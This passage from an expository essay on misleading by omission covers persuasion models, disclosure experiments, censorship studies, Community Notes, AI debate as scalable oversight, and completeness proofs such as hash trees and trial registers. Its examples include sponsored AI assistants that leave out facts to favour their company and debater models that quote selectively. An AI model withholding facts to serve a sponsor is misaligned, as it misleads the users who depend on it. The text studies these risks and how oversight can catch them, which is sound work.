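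Collina and colleagues illustrate the assumption with medical assistants sponsored by drug companies. Suppose a doctor must prescribe drug A or drug B. She values the right drug for a patient at 10 and the wrong one at 0. Each company cares about the patient as much as she does, but also gains 6 when she prescribes its drug and loses 6 when she prescribes the other.

| Prescription | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Average of A and B |
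|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, for a patient who needs A | 10 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| A, for a patient who needs B | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| B, for a patient who needs B | 10 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| B, for a patient who needs A | 0 | −6 | 6 | 0 |

Company A wants every patient to get drug A, and company B wants them all to get drug B. But the average of the two companies' interests matches the doctor's exactly, so ε is zero.

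Suppose half the patients need drug A and half need drug B, and both assistants leave out how to tell the two groups apart. If the doctor then prescribes A to everyone, she gets 5 on average, company A gets 11 and company B gets −1. If B's assistant explains how to tell the patients apart, all three get 10. Company B gains 11 from this, so its assistant will explain, although company A loses 1. The companies' average gain is 5, the same as the doctor's.

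The protection disappears if both companies want to hide the same fact. Suppose a cheap drug C, whose maker has no assistant, is equally likely to be worth 14 or 0 to every patient, and each company loses 12 when the doctor prescribes it. The assistants explain how to choose between A and B but do not mention C's trials. Each company now gets 16 or 4 from every patient. If the doctor learned that C works and switched to it, each would get 14 − 12 = 2, so neither wants to tell her. She gets 10 on average, but would get 12 if the assistants also told her whether C works.

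The average of the companies' interests undervalues C by 12. The constant *c* can at best halve this error, so ε is 6, and the theorem allows the doctor to lose up to 12. If C's maker also launches an assistant, and gains 18 when she prescribes C and loses 6 when she prescribes A or B, the three companies' stakes average −2 whichever drug she prescribes. The constant can cancel that, so ε is zero again. C's maker also has a strong incentive to mention the trials.

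The assistants have to compete as well as disagree. In another example from Collina and colleagues, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each plan as if the other did not exist, and the judge then combines what they tell her. Of every 90 defendants, 60 are guilty, so the judge convicts by default and the prosecutor sees no need to investigate. The defence lawyer's investigation points to innocence for all 30 innocent defendants and for 30 of the guilty ones. Each of these 60 is equally likely to be guilty or innocent as far as the judge can tell, so she acquits them all. A prosecutor who expected this would have exposed the 30 guilty defendants among them.

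A user may not have time to consult every assistant. If she tries them all out and then uses only the one that serves her best, her loss is again at most 2ε in equilibrium, and this result drops the assumption that an aligned assistant could teach her the best action. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) similarly finds that a learner who chooses one sender receives the full benefit of the senders' information if the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences.

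### What competing assistants have in common

The providers' interests might average out to the user's because their commercial stakes are opposed, or because every provider tries to serve the user but misses in its own way. Collina and colleagues show that if these errors are independent and zero on average, the plain average of enough providers' interests will be close to the user's. With ten possible actions, ten states of the world and interests measured from 0 to 1, their formula requires 415 providers to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1, and the theorem then still allows a loss of 0.2. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case and a better choice of weights can improve on the plain average.

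Providers that train on the same data or face the same pressures will share some errors, and averaging cancels only the errors they don't share. If the same law or the same advertisers biased every assistant against drug C, a hundred assistants would protect the doctor no better than two.

Competition may also fail to reveal a fact missing from every assistant's training data. The theorem compares the user's result with what she could achieve if she knew everything the assistants know, so the theorem's guarantee can hold even if she never learns that fact. Chatbots trained on text from which censors have removed a subject could compete fiercely and still never mention it.

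The theorem also requires the user to be a sophisticated learner, who understands how each assistant behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. Collina and colleagues have a version in which she makes some mistakes in choosing an action, but she must still interpret the conversations correctly. They acknowledge that equilibria like these are hard to compute even in simpler settings, and cite *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024), which proves that in the worst case both the learner's best response and the senders' equilibrium are hard to find. Real companies and users may therefore not behave as the theorem assumes.

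### Senders who know only their own part

The assistants in that model all have the same information, so any of them can reveal what another leaves out. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies senders who each know only part of the truth. For example, two sellers might each know whether their own product is good or bad, but have only a rough idea of the other's. A buyer gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 from a bad one, and can choose to buy nothing. Each seller wants only to make the sale, and publicly commits to a rule for reporting quality.

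Suppose each product is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the other, and seller B reports honestly. If seller A is honest too, he makes the sale when only his product is good and half the time when both are good, which is 37.5% of the time overall. He does better by giving the same favorable report whatever the quality. The buyer then learns nothing about his product, but when B's is bad she has no better option, and she buys from A if she is indifferent. A now makes the sale 50% of the time, and half the products he sells are bad. B cannot expose him because B does not know which of A's products are bad.

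Teja and colleagues work out exactly when honesty is an equilibrium if the buyer always makes the best choice on the evidence. If she splits her purchases evenly when both products are good, the chance that both are good must be at least twice the chance that only A's is, and at least twice the chance that only B's is. Honesty would be an equilibrium, for instance, if both were good 49% of the time, only A's 15% of the time, and only B's 15% of the time. A vague seller loses the sale whenever his rival can honestly report a good product, so vagueness loses more sales when good products are common.

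The buyer can make honesty an equilibrium, whatever the probabilities are, by announcing in advance how she will respond to the reports. One such rule is to buy from A with a probability equal to the chance, given the reports, that only his product is good plus half the chance that both are. If A is vague, she now buys from him only half the time when B's product is bad and a quarter of the time when it is good. A's overall chance of a sale is back to 37.5%, so he gains nothing by being vague. If both sellers are honest, she gets a good product whenever there is one. Similar rules work with more than two sellers.

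However, the buyer must keep to her rule even when she would rather break it. If she is 70% sure that A's product is good and knows that B's is bad, she would like to buy from A, but the rule makes her walk away 30% of the time. This particular rule also gives A the same chance of a sale whether he is honest or vague, so he has no incentive to prefer either. Teja and colleagues accept that other equilibria may leave the buyer worse off.

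## What happened when learners heard rival senders

Sellers who know only about their own products can't expose each other's omissions, but they can compete by telling the buyer more than their rivals do, because a buyer may prefer the seller who seems to hide least. Two laboratory experiments have tested this kind of competition. Sellers disclosed more in both, but buyers were clearly better off in only one.

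### Four sellers and a buyer who relaxed

Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams* (2018), reports an experiment with 160 students at the University of Mannheim, designed with the economist Stefan Penczynski. Each seller had a product worth between 200 and 1,000 points and knew its exact value. The seller also received ten pieces of evidence, each equal to the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 100. Sellers could show buyers any of the ten but could not alter them. Buyers knew there were ten, saw only those the seller showed, and made a bid. Sellers earned more from higher bids, while buyers did best by bidding what they thought the product was worth.

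If a product is worth 500, the best five of its ten pieces of evidence will average about 574. A naive buyer who sees those five will bid 574, and a sophisticated one will bid about 74 points less.

In one version, each buyer faced a single seller. In the other, four sellers showed their evidence, and each buyer chose one seller before bidding.

| | One seller | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of evidence shown, out of ten | 4.7 | 6.2 |
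| Average of the evidence shown, minus the true value | 75 | 39 |
| Amount the buyer took off that average | 67 | 14 |
| Bid, minus the true value | 6 | 25 |
| Buyer's average earnings | 40.5 | 42.7 |

(With four sellers, the second, third and fourth rows cover only the sellers that buyers chose. The single sellers' figures do not quite add up because a few of them showed nothing.)

Competition roughly halved the exaggeration in the evidence buyers relied on. But buyers with one seller corrected for about nine-tenths of the exaggeration, while buyers with four corrected for only about a third. Buyers therefore overbid by more with four sellers than with one, even though their evidence was better, and they earned almost the same in both cases.

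Buyers might have stopped correcting because they were rewarding the seller for being open, because they felt safer having picked the seller themselves, or because they assumed that competition would keep sellers honest. To test these explanations, Zhang showed recorded evidence from the earlier sessions to 93 new buyers. In one version, bids did not affect sellers, so buyers had nobody to reward. Another version also removed the choice of seller. A third combined evidence from four sellers who had never faced a rival.

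The new buyers took off less than 2 points on average in all three versions. In the third they overbid by 56 points, because those sellers had been more selective. Generosity and the choice of seller therefore explain little of the change. Zhang could not say what caused it, but suggested that four sets of evidence might be harder to think about than one.

In a later paper, *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025) confirm that competition increases disclosure but also makes buyers more naive, which cancels out the benefit. They find that merely describing a situation as competitive changes how buyers behave, and they compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks when they feel safer, as drivers might after a seat belt law. A firm could exploit buyers' reaction by appearing to have more competition than it does.

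Zhang's competing sellers still hid nearly four in ten pieces of evidence, and their buyers had dropped much of the suspicion they needed. This is a problem for the argument that competition protects naive learners, because that argument works only if rivals reveal all the evidence, so that nobody has to be suspicious.

In another version, sellers could pay 15 points for five extra pieces of evidence, and the buyer didn't know whether they had. Competing sellers bought the extra evidence 110 times, and in 50 of those cases they showed exactly ten pieces. The ten looked like the standard full set but were only part of what the seller had, and they averaged about 50 points more than the true value.

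Buyers knew that sellers had this option and became a little more suspicious. Those with a single seller now took off 73 points and overbid by less than 2, while those with four took off only 19 and still overbid by 19. A follow-up study, *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty* (Koch, Penczynski and Zhang, 2025), also found that buyers adjusted quite well when they were unsure how much evidence a seller had. Buyers can evidently be suspicious when prompted, but competing sellers seem to make them less so.

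### Two senders with one number each

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, found a clearer benefit in an experiment where 173 people at the University of Nottingham played a simpler game. Each sender received a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver reported or guessed the number and earned more for being accurate. Senders earned more when the receiver's answer was high.

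Some receivers faced one sender, while others faced two, gave an answer for each, and named the one they preferred. The preferred sender had a 75% chance of counting for payment, so a sender could lose the round by staying silent.

| Sender's number | Share revealing it, one sender | Share revealing it, two senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
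| 5 | 97% | 98% |

When one sender revealed a number and the other did not, receivers nearly always preferred the one who had revealed it, which gave senders with middling numbers a reason to reveal theirs. Receivers earned significantly more with two senders than with one, partly because they could avoid silent senders. Without that advantage, the gain was only marginally significant.

Receivers did not get better at interpreting silence. The average hidden number fell from 1.85 with one sender to 1.62 with two, because senders disclosed more of the middling numbers. But receivers' average guess about a hidden number fell only slightly, from 2.29 to 2.23. They therefore overestimated hidden numbers by an average of 0.62 with two senders, up from 0.44 with one.

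Receivers' guesses about a silent sender were about the same whether the other sender had revealed a number or had also stayed silent, although Sheth had expected a revealed number to draw attention to a blank beside it. Receivers got no feedback between rounds, however, so they had little chance to discover that their guesses were too generous.

The two experiments probably had different results because their senders could disclose different things. In Sheth's game, a sender who revealed anything revealed the whole truth, so even a naive receiver gained from every extra disclosure. Zhang's sellers could disclose more and still show a flattering selection, which buyers had to correct for. A drug company choosing which of ten trials to disclose is more like Zhang's sellers.

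Both experiments show what happens when rivals compete to look open. Neither tests Milgrom and Roberts' main result, which requires a sender who gains from the truth and can prove it, because Zhang's sellers had no evidence about each other's products and Sheth's senders did not know each other's numbers. Zhang also mentions a field study by Burks and colleagues, who found that more competition between banks led them to voluntarily disclose more information, especially bad news.

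### Free access to the foreign press

A rival sender, such as a foreign newspaper, can print evidence that a Chinese newspaper leaves out, but readers still have to find it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether they would.

The Chinese government blocks many foreign websites, including those of the *New York Times*, the BBC and Reuters. People can bypass the block with software that sends their traffic through servers abroad. Such software was cheap and widely available when the study began in 2015, but only about 3% of internet users in China regularly paid for it.

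Chen and Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. They left students who already used such software out of the random assignment. A summary of the study, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, puts the number randomly assigned at 1,400. (SCCEI is a Stanford research centre on the Chinese economy.)

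Some of these students got a free 18-month subscription to one of the best services, which normally cost $25 a month. A random subgroup of them also got four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months, the researchers sent newsletters that introduced foreign news sites and pointed out that these often covered sensitive events differently from Chinese sites. For the next two months, they sent four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students earned $2.50 for each correct answer, up to $10 in total.

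Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half the students never used the software, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Students who received the same encouragement but no subscription also hardly differed from those who received nothing.

Students who had both the free subscription and the quizzes kept reading foreign news after the quizzes stopped in March 2016. The study ran until April 2017. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to continue. They also came to trust foreign news outlets more, which suggests that the other students had underestimated what they were missing.

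Students might instead have stayed away out of fear. Chen and Yang think this unlikely, partly because most students used the service to visit pornographic sites even though they knew it logged their activity. This evidence is weak because a student might worry much more about a record of political reading. Their stronger evidence is that a few small payments led students to read foreign news for a year afterwards, although the payments did not make reading it any safer.

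The reading increased students' knowledge of events that the Chinese media had censored, including some that the newsletters and quizzes never mentioned. It also made them less satisfied with the government and more likely to plan to leave for graduate school abroad. They became more pessimistic about economic growth and the stock market, as measured by forecasts they were paid to get right. Chen and Yang ranked the students on a combination of all these measures. Access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

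That is a modest shift for 18 months, but giving students another source changed their views on many subjects at once, which is some of the best evidence that filtered news shapes a worldview. It doesn't show that every new view was more accurate. Greater pessimism about the economy may or may not have been justified. The *New York Times* also selects what it prints, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a second sender, not of giving students all the evidence.

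Chen and Yang describe the students as moderately aware of censorship beforehand but unable to correct for it fully. A person can know that the news leaves out sensitive events without knowing what those events were.

What these students learned did not spread far. If a student regularly read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. At that rate, about one in eight roommates would learn of an event they would otherwise have missed. The researchers could not see what students told friends outside the room, so the news may have spread further.

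In a simulation based on these figures, giving many more students free access left most of them uninformed. When every student also got the encouragement, enough started reading for the news to reach everyone. The simulation assumes that the government would not respond, which seems doubtful.

"We need to tell people where to look," Yang said in an article by the American Economic Association. Censors can do this by accident, because noticing an omission can prompt people to look for what is missing. Chen and Yang cite work by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts on China's sudden blocking of Instagram in 2014. Many users got software to reach Instagram again, and then visited other blocked sites such as Twitter for the first time. In Chen and Yang's own study, students who noticed that the government had blocked *The Economist* in April 2016 spent significantly more time reading it. But most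 of the foreign press had been out of reach for so long that few students missed it.

### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

Many Americans who are loyal to one news channel rarely watch its rivals, even though they could switch at any time. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid some of these viewers to watch a rival channel, and described the results in *The Manifold Effects of Partisan Media on Viewers' Beliefs and Attitudes* (2022).

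Researchers recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel. In September 2020, they offered about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN, a more liberal rival, for up to seven hours a week. The other viewers carried on as before.

Broockman and Kalla studied what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel reports the facts that suit its side and omits those that don't. That month, CNN concentrated on Covid-19 and the government's handling of it, while Fox gave more time to violence at racial justice protests and to portraying Joe Biden as an extremist.

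The viewers who switched learned some of what Fox had left out. They were about 5 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that some people suffer from long Covid, and about 6 points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better. Their support for voting by post was about 7 points higher. Any shift is notable, because these viewers were mostly committed Republicans and a presidential election was a few weeks away.

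They also became less likely to agree that Fox would report it if Donald Trump did something wrong. This is a different kind of learning because it is about the channel itself. A viewer who has noticed one gap in a channel's coverage can be more suspicious of its silence on other subjects, as a sophisticated learner should.

When the payments ended, the Fox viewers went back to their usual channel, and most of the effects had faded when the researchers surveyed them again about two months later. The Beijing students kept reading after their payments stopped, and their views stayed changed, perhaps because they had found a source they had barely known, whereas the Fox viewers already knew about CNN and had decided against it. The studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

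The experiment also cannot separate the effect of omission from the effects of other differences between the channels. CNN's presenters, for example, argued for their interpretations as well as reporting facts. CNN also filtered the news, so someone who switched to it completely would have replaced one set of omissions with another.

### Notes under misleading posts

Readers would not have to look for a rival source if the missing facts appeared next to the original claim. The social network X does something like this with Community Notes. Volunteers write a note giving context for a post, and others rate whether it helps. X shows the note to everyone only if raters who have usually disagreed about past notes agree that this one is helpful.

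*Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Isaac Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) studied about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes, comparing posts that received a visible note with similar posts that did not. Notes reduced reposts by about 46% after they appeared, but by only slightly more than 10% over the whole life of a post.

These two figures differ because notes appear late. Together they imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had usually happened before the note appeared. Since July 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which could speed up the writing. People still have to rate each note before it appears, so some of the delay will remain.

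Slaughter and colleagues measured what people did with a post but didn't measure what they believed after reading the note. Their study covered misleading posts in general, so it cannot show whether notes work as well against half-truths as against lies. Half-truths are probably harder, because volunteers, like Simion's fact-checkers, have to know what is missing. A note about a politically awkward omission also needs approval from people on the side that would prefer to leave it uncorrected.

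### Debate between AI systems

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more controlled kind of competition as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. The proposal rests on the hope that exposing a misleading argument is easier than making one that survives attack.

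Akbir Khan and colleagues tested rival senders in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models read a short story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it. Software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judge could verify that evidence.

For example, a debater might argue that a captain is a coward by quoting the line in which he orders his crew to abandon ship. Her opponent can quote the next line, in which the captain stays behind to steer. Without an opponent, the judge would see only the first quotation, which is genuine but misleading.

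Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments. For judges that were language models, the figures were 76% and 48%. The researchers also tested "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. With consultancy, human judges were right about 78% of the time.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave readers human-written arguments for two competing answers, each followed by a rebuttal. These readers did no better than readers who saw no arguments. Readers in that study had some time with the passage itself, so the arguments had less to add.

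In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models judging stronger ones on reading, mathematics, logic and other subjects. Debate gave better results than consultancy when the consultant was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Debate also gave better results than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks without such a gap, the results were mixed. Debate seems to be most useful where omission is possible, because the judge is missing evidence that a debater can supply.

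*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), tested debate on disputed factual claims about Covid-19, which have less clear answers than questions about short stories and which people care about more. Some of the human judges held mainstream views and others were sceptical of them. Overall, judges were about 10% more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after hearing one. The improvement was about 15% for judges with mainstream beliefs and about 5% for the sceptics, who had more to unlearn.

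These experiments used models that are now well behind the best available. A stronger debater might be better at both exposing omissions and choosing misleading quotations.

The debate experiments were also favourable tests of competition, because the researchers had set up the conditions that competition needs. One debater always gained from convincing the judge of the truth. Both debaters had the same text, so either could supply what the other left out, and the judge had to hear both sides. The sellers in Mannheim had nothing to reveal about each other, and most students in Beijing ignored the foreign press until someone paid them to read it. A debate can fail in the same two ways. If the last page of the story is missing from both models' copies, neither can quote it, and a judge who stops listening after the first speech has heard only one side, just like a judge advised by a single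 consultant.

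## Verification that nothing was left out

When both debaters lack the last page of a story, numbering the pages "1 of 12", "2 of 12" and so on would at least let the judge discover that a page is missing. This numbering is a simple completeness check. It tests whether the sender left out anything relevant, whereas a truth check tests only whether the sender's statements are true.

A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the drug company's four published trials, and the naive learner would still be 90% sure that the drug works. Better truth checks can even lead a sender to say less. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who addresses many people at once, each of whom can verify the message with some effort. As verification gets easier, the sender's best message becomes less informative, because strong claims attract more scrutiny.

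Suppose a public register certifies that the company ran ten trials, without giving any results. Knowing the number of trials is enough to move the learner who could not tell whether there had been four or ten from about 50% to about 13%.

The register can also help the company. If it listed only four trials, the same learner's estimate would rise to 90%. Having seen four favourable results, the learner should expect the register to list four trials 48% of the time and ten trials 52% of the time, and

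0.48 × 90% + 0.52 × 13% ≈ 50%.

An honest company with a short record therefore has as much reason to want the register as a doctor does.

### Checking one fact out of two

Learners often have time to check only part of what they hear. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) work out the best decision rule for such a learner in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, assuming she can announce the rule in advance. In one of their examples, an applicant describes his performance in two previous jobs to an employer who has time to call only one of his old bosses. She wants to hire him only if his average performance was good enough. He wants the job regardless and will say whatever helps him get it.

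Suppose an applicant's score in each of two jobs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and an employer wants to hire people whose two scores add up to at least 1. If she always calls the boss from the first job and hires anyone who scored at least 1/2 there, she makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

She can do better by letting the applicant choose which boss she calls, but she has to raise the bar, because he will choose his better job. With a bar of *z*, she wrongly rejects people whose scores are both below *z* but add up to at least 1. They make up (2*z* − 1)²/2 of all applicants. She wrongly hires people with one score above *z* and a total below 1, who make up (1 − *z*)². If she leaves the bar at 1/2, she is still wrong a quarter of the time. The total is smallest when *z* is 2/3, which gives

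(1/3)²/2 + (1/3)² = 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6.

No rule based on one call can do better. To see why, imagine three applicants. One did well in both jobs, one only in the first and one only in the second, and the employer wants only the one who did well in both. Whatever that applicant says to get hired, she can check at most one of his jobs, and one of the other two could say the same thing and pass the same check. So the chances that she is wrong about each of the three must add up to at least 100%. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, because the three applicants form an L on a grid of possible scores. By dividing applicants into groups of three like this, they prove that she must be wrong at least one time in six.

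The employer might not keep to her rule once she has heard the applicant. Suppose the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and she wants a total of at least 7. Her best rule is to hire anyone who can show her a 5. If an applicant says he scored 5 and 2, the rule requires her to call the first boss. But she might reason that he would not send her there unless the 5 was real, and call the second boss instead.

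Glazer and Rubinstein show that there is an equilibrium in which this would gain her nothing. In it, three applicants say "5 and 2". One is telling the truth, one really scored 5 and 1, and one scored 1 and 2 and lies because he has nothing to lose. If she calls the first boss, she catches the third applicant but hires the second, and if she calls the second boss, the reverse happens. Either way, she is wrong about one of the three. She does worse in some other equilibria, so announcing the rule is still useful.

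An employer who can check only one of an applicant's past jobs should sometimes choose which one at random. Suppose he has had three jobs, each equally likely to have gone well or badly, and she wants to hire people who did well in at least two. With any rule that doesn't use chance, she will be wrong about at least two of the eight possible kinds of applicant. She does better if she asks the applicant to name two jobs that went well, tosses a coin to decide which boss to call, and hires him if that boss agrees. The three kinds of applicant with one good job then get through half the time, so her errors fall to the equivalent of 1.5 kinds in eight. Because the applicant must name both jobs before he knows which one she will check, a single check also discourages him from lying about the other.

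In a later paper, *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006), the speaker chooses which statements to present, and the learner decides in advance which ones will persuade her. "Show me a 5" is one such rule, and it works without phone calls if applicants can hide a reference but cannot forge one.

### When announcing a rule makes no difference

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) studies someone who holds evidence and wants as large a reward as possible. It shows that, under natural conditions, a learner who commits to a reward policy in advance gets the same outcome as one who decides after seeing the evidence. Under those conditions, a learner gains nothing by threatening in advance to treat silence harshly.

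In the town where half the restaurants were inspected, diners estimated the quality behind an empty window at 0.414, and the average squared error of their estimates was 0.057. If they instead announced that they would treat every empty window as a zero, all the inspected restaurants would show their certificates, but diners would badly undervalue the 500 that the inspectors never visited. The error would rise to 0.167. If they announced 0.5, it would be 0.063. No announcement does better than 0.414, which diners would have worked out without one.

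Commitment did help the buyer in Teja and colleagues' example. Her two sellers chose how informative to make their reports, whereas the restaurants can only show or hide certificates they already have.

### Scores that hiding cannot raise

The employer's problem also arises when a machine makes decisions about people. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies this case. At the time, most American colleges required an SAT or ACT score. Some applicants took both tests and reported only the better score, and a college could not distinguish them from applicants who had taken only one.

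In an example from Krishnaswamy and colleagues, each test score is either high or low. A college would like to accept an applicant with a high ACT score who never took the SAT, and reject one with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. It cannot do both, because the second applicant can leave out the SAT score and look like the first. The college does best to accept everyone with a high SAT score and nobody else, which means rejecting the applicant who never took the SAT.

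They call a decision rule "truthful" if nobody can gain by withholding anything. They prove that every truthful rule is equivalent to a list of tests. Each test requires particular pieces of information, and an applicant succeeds by passing any one of them. For example, "Show me a 5 from either job" is a list of two tests, one for each job.

One of their methods adapts logistic regression, a standard technique that adds up points for each fact about a person and accepts people whose total is high enough. In their version, a fact can only add points, and a missing fact adds none. A lender using it has to award points for proof that debts are small instead of deducting points for large debts, because applicants would hide debts that lowered their score.

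The researchers tested this on credit records from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. First they deleted 20% of the entries at random, to represent information missing without any intent to mislead. For comparison, they used an ordinary logistic regression that filled each gap with a typical value, much as a naive learner would. The table shows how often each method decided correctly when it could use all the available facts, with numerical facts sorted into categories. Guessing would be right half the time.

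| | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method, honest applicants | 80.9% | 65.9% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Ordinary method, applicants who withhold | 72.3% | 55.4% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| Truthful method, either kind of applicant | 80.5% | 65.3% | 77.3% | 66.7% |

When all applicants are honest, the truthful method is between 0.4 and 3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary method. If applicants withhold whatever would hurt them, the ordinary method becomes no better than guessing on the data from Poland and Taiwan. The truthful method works without inferring why information is missing, so it protects even a learner that cannot reason about omission.

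The method needs honest records to train on, and the experiment assumes that applicants know the rule and exploit it perfectly. The method also penalizes people who are missing information but aren't hiding anything. An immigrant with no credit history gets no points for credit history, even if she is reliable. Krishnaswamy and colleagues regard this as partly unavoidable, because if the lender accepted empty forms, everybody would send one.

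### Proving that an answer is complete

These rules make omission less rewarding, but the learner still cannot tell whether it has seen everything. Suppose a doctor wants a list of every trial that a company began in 2023 and does not trust the company to supply a complete one. The company can use cryptography to commit to all its records at once and later prove that an answer leaves out no matching record.

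The method uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

1. It sorts the records by start date and computes the fingerprint of each.
2. It joins the fingerprints in neighbouring pairs and computes a fingerprint for each pair. That gives four fingerprints. It repeats the step to get two, and then one, which is called the root.
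3. It publishes the root where everyone can see it.

This structure is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The company can no longer add, remove or alter a record without changing the root.

To prove that record 4 is in the tree, the company sends the record with three fingerprints: those of record 3, records 1 and 2 together, and records 5 to 8 together. The doctor's software combines them in the right order and checks that the result matches the published root. Even with a million records, each proof needs only 20 fingerprints.

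Now suppose records 3, 4 and 5 are the trials from 2023. The company sends all three, along with records 2 and 6, and a proof for each. Every proof also establishes the record's position, because it specifies whether to join each fingerprint on the left or the right. The doctor can see that the five records are next to each other, that record 2 is from 2022 and that record 6 is from 2024. There is no room for another 2023 trial between them. If the company left out record 4, the positions would jump from 3 to 5. (Dummy records at each end of the list make this work for the earliest and latest trials too.)

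The proof works only if the records are in date order. A company could put an embarrassing 2023 trial in position 8, among the trials from later years, and the doctor would never see it. To rule this out, either an auditor has to read through the dates once or the company has to supply a further cryptographic proof that they are in order. Everyone also needs the same root, since a company could otherwise commit to one set of records for doctors and another for regulators.

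A check like this could have helped Ann, the driver whose AI assistant told her about a drug's other side effect but not the drowsiness. If a regulator published the root of a list of known side effects, software on her phone could verify that the assistant had passed on every entry for her drug. The software could not verify a summary the assistant wrote in its own words.

A hash tree proves completeness only for what the sender put into it. A company that already knows a trial failed can leave it out before computing the root. The commitment is much more useful if the company must make it before learning which trials it will want to hide.

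### Registration before the results are known

A trial register achieves this timing without cryptography. The company publicly records that the trial exists before the first patient joins, when it does not yet know whether the trial will go well. It also records the primary outcome, which is the outcome that will decide whether the drug worked.

Naming the outcome matters because a published trial can also mislead by omission. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes. By the usual statistical standard, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is

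1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%.

With 20 outcomes, the chance that at least one looks favorable by luck is about 40%. Researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the results can present the lucky one and say little about the rest.

The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a committee of leading medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. A company that hoped to publish a successful trial therefore had to register it before knowing the result. Registrations rose by 73% in five months of 2005, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials.

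Registering a trial late defeats the purpose because, as *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* warns, researchers who have already seen their data could switch to a more flattering outcome. More than ten years after the editors' announcement, Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) noted in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* that many trials were still unregistered or had been registered late.

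### Antidepressants before and after

Researchers need a complete record to measure how much the published one leaves out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a record for new drugs. It receives trial plans before the trials start, and a company must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to get a drug approved.

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared positive, but the FDA had judged only 51% of the trials in its files positive.

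The companies had omitted results in two ways, by leaving some unfavorable trials unpublished and by publishing others as if they were positive. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that all but one of these were published in journals. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* counts 23 trials with unpublished results, so 22 of them must have been among the 36 that were not positive. If 94% of the 51 published trials looked positive, that makes 48, of which 37 were positive and 11 were not. A register that only counted trials would have exposed the 22 unpublished trials but not the 11 that were published as positive.

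Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer drugs.

| | 12 older drugs, approved 1987–2002 | 4 newer drugs, approved 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 51% | 50% |
| Share of the other trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
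| Drug's advantage over placebo, FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Drug's advantage over placebo, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The last two rows are in standard deviations. The journals still made the newer drugs look better than they were, but the exaggeration had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. For the two newest drugs, the researchers found no selective reporting.

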